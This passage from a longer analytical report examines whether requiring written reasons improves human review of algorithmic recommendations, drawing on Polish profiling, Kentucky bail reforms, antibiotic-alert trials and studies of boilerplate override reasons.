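The recorded rate may also have missed some disagreement. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's decision was final in many areas but only one part of a broader assessment in others, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Clerks could do this discreetly during the interview, because they had to match what people said to fixed options, including 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. A clerk who knew the scoring could pick the option that led to the desired profile, and the file would then record an agreement. How often this happened is unknown.

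Poland abolished the system in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with how clerks reviewed its results. The state audit office had found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The evidence from Kentucky is better for judging cause and effect, because the state introduced recommendations for some defendants and not for others. After an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Money bail requires the defendant to post money to get out, so release without it is more lenient. Kentucky's judges already received a points-based score that predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested.

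In June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 added recommendations to defendants' risk scores. Judges were to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise, and "flight risk" was a sufficient reason. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Kentucky judges therefore had to justify the harsher choice, whereas a Home Office caseworker has to justify the more lenient one.

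In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. She analysed about 131,000 cases in two ways.

The differences-in-differences method compares how two groups changed over the same period. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011, and high-risk defendants didn't. Suppose lenient decisions had risen by 14 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second (invented numbers). The estimated effect of the recommendation would be the 12-point difference, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Albright found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the law took effect.

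The other method, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants just either side of it are much alike, except that after June 2011 those on one side came with a recommendation. Comparing the two sides directly would not isolate the recommendation's effect, because other things also differed across the line, presumably including the label of "moderate" or "high". Those differences existed before the reform too, so Albright measured the gap in lenient decisions across the line in both periods and subtracted the old gap from the new one.

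By both methods, lenient decisions rose by around 50%, or 10 to 15 percentage points across all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. This implies that judges had been lenient with roughly 20–30% of these defendants and were now lenient with roughly 30–45%. They still went against the recommendation more often than they followed it, so having to give a two-word reason evidently didn't deter them much.

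One explanation Albright considers for the increase is that recommendations protect judges from blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame to the legislature that wrote it. In the cost model, this reduces L, the reviewer's loss from accepting a wrong recommendation. The other explanation is that recommendations affect judges only by telling them something about the defendant, but then House Bill 463 should have changed nothing, because judges had the same risk scores before and after.

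Her results fit the second explanation, but also others. The recommendation came with a duty to give a reason and the authority of a statute, so some judges may have been avoiding the extra step or doing what they thought the legislature wanted. Saving two words seems too small an incentive to explain so large an increase. Deference to the law is harder to rule out, and in practice it might be indistinguishable from cover.

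Black defendants benefited less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical risk scores. This was mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that a recommendation gave them less political cover. Requiring judges to give a reason did little to guard against this gap. A judge can write "flight risk" about any defendant, so an auditor who finds the phrase in two files can't tell whether the judge would have treated the two people alike.

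Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), follows Kentucky's figures over several years. She found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Since the law still required a reason for departing from recommendations, the requirement can't have been enough to keep judges following them. Judges may have learned that nobody challenged a stock phrase given as the reason, or the cover that Albright describes may have mattered less once the reform was no longer new. An evaluation that covered only the first few months would have overstated the law's effect.

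New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since January 2017, requires judges to include an explanation in any release order that goes against a risk assessment's recommendation, but not in one that follows it. For detention before trial, the Act requires written findings and reasons whatever the assessment recommended.

The detention rule requires an explanation for the outcome that harms the defendant most, whether or not the decision departs from a tool's recommendation. Under a similar rule, caseworkers using IPIC would have to explain every decision to detain, including those where they agreed with the recommendation. New Jersey's experience can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because the state nearly eliminated money bail at the same time, and any effect of the explanations is hard to separate from that much larger change.

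### A target for agreeing with an algorithm

The American company NaviHealth reportedly penalised disagreement much more directly. The UnitedHealth subsidiary managed older patients' care after they left hospital, and used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days each patient would need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length and had narrowed the target to 1% that year. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal.

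UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and didn't make coverage decisions. That doesn't contradict the reported target, since staff can make every decision themselves and still be required to match a prediction. On a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If managers averaged the figure across a caseload, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

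STAT's reporting is good evidence that the target existed, but it doesn't show how many patients lost care because of it. A lawsuit filed the same month alleges that patients who appealed denials won more than 90% of the time. But it also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so their success rate can't be used as the error rate for all denials.

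### What a low override rate can and cannot prove

If an organisation knows how often its tool is wrong, it can use the override rate to work out the largest share of errors its reviewers could have caught. Reviewers correct an error only by overriding it, so if they override a share r of recommendations and a share q is wrong, they catch at most r/q of the errors. In Poland, r was just under 1%. If a tenth of the profiles were wrong, clerks caught fewer than one in ten of the errors, even if every override was correct. If only one profile in 200 was wrong, they could have caught every error.

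An organisation can't work out q from its override rate, but it can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by re-examining a random sample of the cases where they agreed with the AI. The Home Office does something similar by having officials check selected cases under the IPIC rules used to share cases with other public bodies. Privacy International objects that this leaves the other cases unchecked, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to protect each person.

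A modest random sample can give a useful estimate of the error rate. If checkers review 300 random acceptances and find no mistakes, the error rate among all acceptances is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is about three divided by the sample size. But this only works if the checkers can recognise a mistake, and Privacy International found no evidence that the Home Office's checkers had more training or information than the caseworkers they were checking.

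Finding out why reviewers agreed requires changing the burden of giving reasons while keeping the tool's predictions the same, as Kentucky did. But Kentucky introduced the recommendation, the reason requirement and the new law at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. A cleaner test would keep the recommendation fixed and ask only some reviewers for a reason.

A low override rate can have legal consequences, whatever its cause. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision even though a bank formally decided on the loan, because a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Privacy International wants the ICO to take the same approach, although the ruling doesn't bind UK regulators. If the ICO did, it could treat an organisation's decisions as automated because reviewers almost never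 override the AI, even if nobody has shown that any of those decisions were wrong.

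## Does having to write a reason change the decision?

The cost model treats a written reason only as five minutes of work. On that assumption, requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding achieves nothing that deleting the override box wouldn't achieve with less work. But psychologists have found that expecting to explain yourself to somebody, which they call accountability, can also change how carefully people think, though only under certain conditions. A text box under "Accept" meets some of those conditions better than others.

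### When expecting to explain yourself helps

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known experiments in the 1980s. In one from 1983, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The order made no difference to people who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still swayed those who found out only after reading everything.

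*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises results showing that accountable people were less likely to explain someone's behaviour by their character while ignoring their circumstances. Those who expected to face someone with a different position either changed their own views or thought about them in a more complex way.

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock tried to separate better thinking from changing your view to suit the listener. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear if they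 know what that is, and to defend decisions they have already committed to. Lerner (2003) developed this into a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse.

*Do the Right Thing* describes how knowing an audience's preferences affects decisions inside companies. In an advertising agency, research staff are likely to favour the quantitative style of their supervisors, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Asking either group to justify an answer can push that group further towards its department's way of deciding, regardless of which way is more accurate.

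If a box for reasons opens after the reviewer clicks "Accept", the reviewer has already decided, and on the first case would probably use the box to defend that decision. But someone who handles 40 cases a day expects the box from the second case onwards, so the timing may matter less at work than it did in Tetlock's experiment. The audience is a bigger problem. Reviewers usually know who reads their reasons and what that person wants. If a manager bought the AI to clear a backlog, "I agreed with the system" is easy to defend, and having to write it down might even make reviewers more comfortable agreeing.

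Reviewers can be asked to explain how they reached a decision (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should balance the two, reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability and discusses blind spots in that research.

A justification requirement is a form of process accountability, since the reviewer writes the reason before anybody knows whether the decision was right. This suits AI review, where the outcome is often never known. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Outcome accountability would also be uneven, because reviewers can blame the AI if they wrongly agree with it but not if they wrongly override it. But under process accountability, a reviewer can describe a careful process without having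 followed one.

Where outcomes are known quickly, holding reviewers accountable for them might achieve more than requiring written reasons. Doubling both losses in the cost model, from 10 minutes to 20, raises the longest worthwhile check at q = 0.1 from one minute to two. Requiring reviewers to spend five minutes writing a reason only when they agree raises it to just a minute and a half.

### Accountability and automated aids

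None of Tetlock's experiments involved a machine. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA, studied accountability in people using automated aids in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments never were.

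On six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and 23% followed all of them, even though the students guessed, on average, that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct. The true figure was 94%. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 among students who flew without it.

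In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who weren't held accountable. This is probably the most encouraging result in the older research for anyone who wants to make reviewers explain agreement. But participants in this kind of task could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. Accountability may help much less when a reviewer can only check the AI by spending half an hour with a case file.

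Making professional pilots accountable, however, had no significant effect on their performance. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of computerised cockpits in flight scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but conscientiousness might explain both. Pilots are already held responsible for their mistakes and can die from them, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation may have added little, and the same could be true for doctors and judges, who also answer for their decisions.

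A smaller experiment suggests that accountability matters more when the decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, helped by an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters made students accountable. Few organisations would knowingly deploy a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, and the students may have had little to lose by ignoring it.

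Most of these experiments had an authority figure in the room, which most reviewers don't have. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner without supervision. He told half to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. Because one group believed nobody was recording the game, the difference might come from being observed rather than from expecting to explain anything.

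In all these studies, people expected to answer for their performance. None of the studies tested a text box attached to each decision. Having to fill one in is a much more routine demand, though still a stronger one than a notice telling reviewers that they are responsible.

### The antibiotic alerts

The best evidence on written reasons comes from American primary care. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan to discourage this without restricting what doctors could prescribe.

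An alert appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a patient with a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a cold, flu or acute bronchitis. It briefly stated the guideline. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to tick a box and type a reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The alert warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the field empty, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record. If the clinician cancelled the order, no reason was needed and nothing was added to the record.

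The designers expected this to work in several ways. The alert showed clinicians what their profession considers right and exposed their choice to colleagues. It also made not prescribing the default, which takes less effort and which people tend to regret less if things go badly. Clinicians could leave the field blank, but a visible line would still appear in the record, either their own reason or an unflattering note supplied by the software. An AI review screen could copy this by recording "No reason was given for accepting this recommendation", although that would deter only reviewers who thought somebody might read it.

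The plan included two other interventions. One was an alert that listed alternatives to antibiotics but didn't ask clinicians for a reason. The other was a regular email that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers in the area. Everyone who fell short read in the subject line that they were "not a top performer" and were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive any combination of the three interventions, or none.

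### A null pilot and a successful trial

A pilot at a single Chicago clinic found no effect. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 14 of 28 clinicians to receive an alert that asked for a reason. Antibiotic prescribing for the targeted diagnoses fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it, but it fell about as low among clinicians without the alert (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

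The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the alert could have more than halved the odds of prescribing or more than doubled them. Everyone in the trial had taken a short course on the guidelines, knew they were in a study and could talk to colleagues in other groups. Prescribing fell from 12.3% to under 4% even among the four clinicians who received none of the three interventions. All 28 clinicians together wrote only 46 unnecessary prescriptions that year, so there were few left for the alert to prevent.

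A doctor can avoid this kind of alert by entering a diagnosis that permits antibiotics, much as Polish clerks could choose the answer that led to the profile they wanted. The researchers compared the mix of diagnoses before and during the pilot and found no suggestion that doctors were doing this.

The main trial, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, was better able to detect an effect. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that it included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and that the interventions lasted 18 months. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1% of visits to 13.1% in the control practices, and from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the alert that prompted clinicians to give a reason. The alert therefore accounted for an extra drop of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

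The alert that listed alternatives without asking for a reason did not do significantly better than control. But its estimated effect was 5.0 points, close to the 7.0 points for the alert that asked for a reason, so the trial doesn't clearly show that one alert works better than the other.

The researchers then turned the interventions off and followed prescribing for another year, covering 7,489 visits. CIDRAP reports these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

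| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written reason | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the written-reason group and the controls shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Only the group that had received the emails still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the alerts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image.

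If writing reasons for 18 months had taught clinicians to judge these cases better, the improvement should have lasted longer. The alert seems to have worked mainly while it was in place. This doesn't show whether the effort of typing a reason or the accountability of a visible record was responsible, since both ended together. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) classifies the intervention as a change in the effort an option takes. That seems incomplete, because clinicians could leave the field blank.

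Kentucky's bail law also required a reason for departing from a recommendation, but judges gradually returned to their old habits while the requirement was still in force. They could meet it by writing "flight risk" every time. The antibiotic alert offered no stock phrase and showed the reason to colleagues who would treat the same patient, which may be why its effect lasted longer. This is only a guess, because the two cases differ in so many other ways.

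Wang and Groene also describe a trial on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The investigators sent doctors a list of eligible patients and had them decide whether to prescribe for each one and give a justification. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points more than under usual care, but the confidence interval, from −0.8 to 13.1, includes zero. Adding a comparison with peers brought the estimate to 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5). A 2026 review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. The review groups accountability with audits and feedback, so it can't show the effect of a typed reason alone.

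### Does this carry over to AI?

The antibiotic alerts applied fixed rules and required a written reason from clinicians who departed from the computer's advice. In AI review, this would count as overriding, as when a caseworker rejects a recommendation from the Home Office's tool. The trial shows that people make a choice less often when they have to give a visible written reason for it. It is therefore better evidence that the usual practice of requiring reasons for overrides suppresses them than that requiring reasons for agreement would improve decisions.

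The study also can't show that anyone's judgment improved. The alert appeared only for diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, and not for patients with conditions such as chronic lung disease that might justify an exception. Prescribing antibiotics, the choice that required a written reason, was therefore nearly always wrong, so any drop in prescribing counted as an improvement, whether or not the doctor thought harder about the patient. In signal detection terms, a change in the criterion (less willingness to prescribe) would have looked the same as a gain in sensitivity (better judgment about who needs antibiotics).

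An AI worth using is right most of the time, so pushing reviewers to reject its recommendations could do harm. If having to justify agreement made reviewers reject seven more recommendations in every 100, the acceptance rate would fall by seven points whether they were catching errors or mostly reversing good advice.

The prescriber also saw an objection after choosing an antibiotic, with the relevant guideline stated on the screen. A reviewer who has to explain agreeing with the AI sees no objection and gets no hint about what might be wrong. The easiest reason to give is usually the AI's own rationale.

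### Making people think before they accept AI output

More recent experiments use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that people must complete before continuing and that are meant to make them think. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published one such experiment on AI-assisted writing. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States to review GPT-4o's output on five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, the AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

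Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. Then they went through one of four procedures, depending on their group:

- The "Assumptions" group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted there, either by choosing from a list or by typing an answer.
- The "WhatIf" group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
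- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

Every participant then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted it as over-reliance each time a participant accepted a plan that contained an error.

Over-reliance was lowest with the Assumptions exercise and highest with WhatIf, a statistically significant difference. The reported effect size (Cramér's V of 0.19) implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless nearly everyone or nearly no one caught the errors. Neither exercise differed significantly from the control condition, in which people simply clicked "Proceed". The Assumptions group had 45 people and the control group 60, each judging three flawed plans, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of less than about 11 points. It therefore shows that the choice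 of question affects over-reliance, but not that asking a question reduces it.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the Assumptions group at less than half those in the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45). But the four groups are in the reverse of their order in the raw figures. The tasks are reversed too, so people appear to do better on flawed plans than on sound ones. The analysis most likely modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback by mistake, in which case the Assumptions group did better than the control group, which had no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues don't raise this possibility and treat the result as a reduction in accuracy, so it would be unwise to rely on it as evidence that the exercise either helps or harms accuracy.

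Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit over doing one, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. Overall mental workload was similar in all four groups. People in the Assumptions group examined more than the one required step, so they weren't just doing the minimum needed to continue.

In a separate set of 12 interviews, one person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. A general request for a reason might not have led them to that assumption. Another participant said the hypothetical questions interrupted their thinking.

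This experiment has four limits as evidence on whether writing a reason changes a decision. Participants could complete the Assumptions exercise by picking an answer from a list. They explained the AI's thinking rather than their own. They did the exercise whether they accepted or rejected the output, so it added the same work to either choice. The control group also wrote feedback, so every group did some writing.

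Tao and colleagues' experiment with student writers comes closer because it varies the writing requirement, but that requirement also covers both acceptances and rejections. Neither experiment isolates the effect of requiring a reason only for agreement.

An experiment to test this would show everyone the same recommendations and randomly assign them to give no reasons, reasons only for overriding, reasons only for agreeing, or reasons for both. The most useful comparison might be between the group that gives no reasons and the group that gives reasons for both. Within each of these groups, agreeing and overriding require the same amount of writing, so any difference in errors between the groups would come from writing, or from expecting somebody to read it, and not from one choice being easier than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong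 recommendations that people accept, the experimenters would need about 390 judgments of wrong recommendations in each group, and more if each person made several.

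## Do reviewers write real reasons or boilerplate?

Writing a reason specific to the case might make a reviewer think harder about it, but typing "CCCC" won't. Most of the research on what people enter comes from hospitals, where doctors must give a reason to override prescribing software's warning about an order. These warnings follow fixed rules, and the reasons explain disagreement with them. Reasons for agreeing with an AI could easily be emptier, since someone who agrees has no objection to describe.

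### What doctors put in the override box

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted the reasons doctors gave for 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and could then type a comment. In 38% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed a comment in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

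The decisions were much better than the reasons doctors gave for them. Two researchers checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. Their sample gave rare kinds of alert about as much weight as common ones, and weighting each kind by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to roughly 87%. Many of the alerts were unhelpful. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths for a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. Boilerplate is therefore weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong. But the researchers also checked 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies and judged only 16 appropriate. Reading "physician approved override" would not have helped anyone identify the other 21.

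Stock phrases also dominate in newer data. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and three menu options made up 87% of the reasons. They most often chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts were about allergies.

Few audits check whether the reasons are true. Slight, Seger and colleagues did in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), which examined the reasons prescribers gave for overriding warnings about dangerous drug interactions. They took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, drew eight overrides from each, and searched the patients' charts.

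| Reason the prescriber chose | What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

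The reason that sounded most responsible was the least reliable, and the least informative reason usually had some basis. However, "any possible reason" is a generous standard. These prescribers also overrode more than their colleagues, so the figures may be worse than average.

Slight and colleagues also report that 68% of overrides were appropriate, but that figure depends partly on the reasons prescribers selected. Their counts imply that every override marked "already tolerated", or marked "other" without explanation, passed the first screening. A prescriber could have raised the figure by choosing a different reason from the menu.

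Doctors often justify overriding a drug interaction alert with a promise such as "will monitor". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten American healthcare sites, which each offered between 3 and 100. Promises to monitor or take precautions were one of three categories that together covered 78% of overrides. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at another hospital promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 60% of overrides. A promise is convenient because nobody can show that it's false when the doctor makes it, and usually nobody checks later.

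Sometimes the menu offers reviewers little except boilerplate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could say that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart, or they could pick "other". They chose one of the four planned actions in 89% of overrides. The menu had no option for saying that the advice was wrong. Doctors expressed that disagreement in 98 typed comments, writing that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another physician was responsible.

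### Would a better menu help?

Tailoring the list of reasons to the type of alert helps somewhat. In *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) had 22 clinicians use both a standard list and a tailored one, in random order. Across 1,829 alerts, clinicians using the tailored list gave more reasons that fitted the alert and typed more comments, but there was no detectable change in nonsense answers. The trial measured whether a reason suited that type of alert, which is a much weaker test than whether it was true of the patient.

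An auditor can test a more specific reason. At one American hospital, intensive care staff could override an alert without explanation or choose a reason from a short list. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined the 93 that involved the most important kinds of alert. Staff were justified in 40 of 48 allergy cases and 21 of 30 dosing cases, but in none of the 15 cases about drug interactions. How far an organisation could trust the reason therefore depended on the type of alert.

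Typed comments are rarer than menu choices but can contain much more information. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read comments on 120 alert rules at a Boston healthcare network. The comments averaged 25 characters, and some were just abuse ("you are stupid"), but they led the researchers to faults in 75 of the rules. One rule warned of low potassium in patients taking a heart drug, and doctors kept replying that the potassium was normal. The alert was firing whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Fixing this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Length is therefore a poor test of boilerplate, because even a short, rude comment can still be about the case.

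### Recording a fact or defending a judgment

Doctors do much better when they only have to record what an antibiotic is for. *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues, 2023) compared 350 prescriptions from a Chicago medical centre with the doctors' notes. The reason in the mandatory field matched the notes in 92.5% of cases. Ten of the 26 discrepancies were harmless, because the doctor had typed the right condition under "other" instead of picking it from the menu. Half of the 16 real errors were mix-ups between urinary and genital tract infections, which the hospital addressed by rewording the menu. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (Oertli, Staub and colleagues, 2024) found a 95.2% match in 644 prescriptions from walk-in clinics in Tennessee.

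This kind of field probably works because the doctor already knows the answer. Someone who has just diagnosed a throat infection can click "throat infection" on the list, and lying would save no effort. Defending a judgment is harder because the doctor has to work out why the choice was right, may not fully know, and may suspect that the true reason ("the alert is usually wrong") won't satisfy whoever reads it. The Harvard audit found a similar difference within a single menu, where statements about the patient's past proved true more than twice as often as promises to monitor.

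The high match rates show that doctors were consistent, but they are weak evidence that patients had the infections recorded, because the same doctor usually wrote both the note and the reason within a few minutes. The Tennessee clinics' menu labelled bronchitis "antibiotics typically not indicated", which gave doctors a motive to pick something else. For bronchitis, the reasons matched the notes slightly less often (89%) than billing codes had before the change (92%), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

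Oertli and colleagues also found that the share of prescriptions acceptable under local or national guidelines rose from 79% to 85% after the field became mandatory. They suggest that having to name a condition made doctors justify the prescription to themselves. The study had no comparison group, and the reviewers knew which period each prescription came from. The reviewers also judged each antibiotic against the diagnosis in the notes, so a doctor who recorded a diagnosis that better justified antibiotics would also have raised the share.

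People who leave a reason field blank may have a good reason or an embarrassing one. Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, reviewed 2,298 antibiotic orders that had no visit or coded infection attached, and found a reason elsewhere in the record for 92%. They then asked doctors about orders with no recorded reason. In 19% of the 62 replies, the antibiotic was for a member of the doctor's family. A mandatory field might have deterred some of those prescriptions, or it might have led some doctors to invent a diagnosis.

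This supports asking people who review AI recommendations which document they checked and what it showed, rather than why they agree. The comparison with antibiotics is imperfect, because a doctor can hardly prescribe without some condition in mind, whereas a benefits officer can accept a recommendation without opening the file.

People seem to have little to say when they agree with an AI. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital pilot in which staff could rate a language model's answers and add a reason. They rated only 47 of 815 answers. They chose no reason from the menu for 60% of positive ratings and 27% of negative ones, and typed a comment with 5 of 25 positive ratings and 13 of 22 negative ones. The most common reason for approval was "Accurate information", which would fit any correct answer. The sample is very small and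 reasons were optional, but this is one of the few studies in which people explained both agreeing and disagreeing with a modern AI system.

### A proposal to make judges explain bail

American courts have argued for years about whether officials should have to write reasons when they follow the default. In Harris County, Texas, a schedule set a bail amount for each offence, and hearing officers dealt with each arrested person by video in one or two minutes. In 2015, they kept to the scheduled amount in about 82% of cases. Judges who reviewed misdemeanour cases the next working day changed the amount less than 1% of the time. These officials treated the schedule much as a hurried reviewer treats an AI's recommendation.

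*Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) proposes that courts justify in writing every bail ruling except release on a simple promise to return. The justification would have to apply the factors in state law, such as the person's ability to pay, to the facts of the case. An official would therefore have to justify following a schedule that calls for money, but not ignoring it and releasing the person on a promise to return. Under Kentucky's rule for its own bail schedule, by contrast, only judges who depart from the schedule must give written reasons.

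Smith deliberately exempts release from the written justification requirement to make it more attractive to courts short of time. He is therefore counting on the paperwork to change what courts decide as well as how they reason. Critics could fairly object that some officials would release dangerous people to avoid writing. He replies that serious charges are the easiest to justify in writing, so the burden would fall mostly on minor cases.

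Smith expects boilerplate. A court could write only "Criminal history", or paste a sentence about its "careful consideration" into hundreds of rulings, and Kentucky's judges have already used "flight risk" as boilerplate. He calls this the persistence of assembly-line justice. Some courts may write nothing. He cites a study of securities cases in which federal judges made a legally required finding only about 13.5% of the time.

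Smith would forbid stock language and have auditors look for repeated phrases. His stronger remedies would stop officials from relying on a pasted sentence to keep someone in jail. A judge reviewing the ruling would consider only the reasons in the original document, and would have to release the person if those were inadequate. The person would also be released automatically if the court missed a deadline, perhaps 48 hours after arrest. This works only if the review is automatic too, because defendants appeal just eight in every 10,000 misdemeanour convictions.

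Two federal appeals courts have refused to impose similar duties. In 2018, the Fifth Circuit struck out a requirement for written reasons in the Harris County case, saying the Constitution didn't require the county to produce 50,000 written opinions a year. It required only that officers state case-specific reasons. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit approved an Alabama form on which judges ticked the factors they had considered. The trial judge had complained that a tick beside "reputation, character, and health" didn't show whether the factor had counted for or against the defendant. The appeals court answered that most of the factors were either present or absent, and that requiring spoken findings would needlessly complicate the process.

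Writing 50,000 reasons a year at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two full-time employees, which a large county could afford. But each reason would take several times longer than the hearing, which is more relevant to Smith's argument that courts are handling too many cases if writing a few sentences per person would overwhelm them. Both rulings concerned what the Constitution requires, so a legislature could still adopt his rule.

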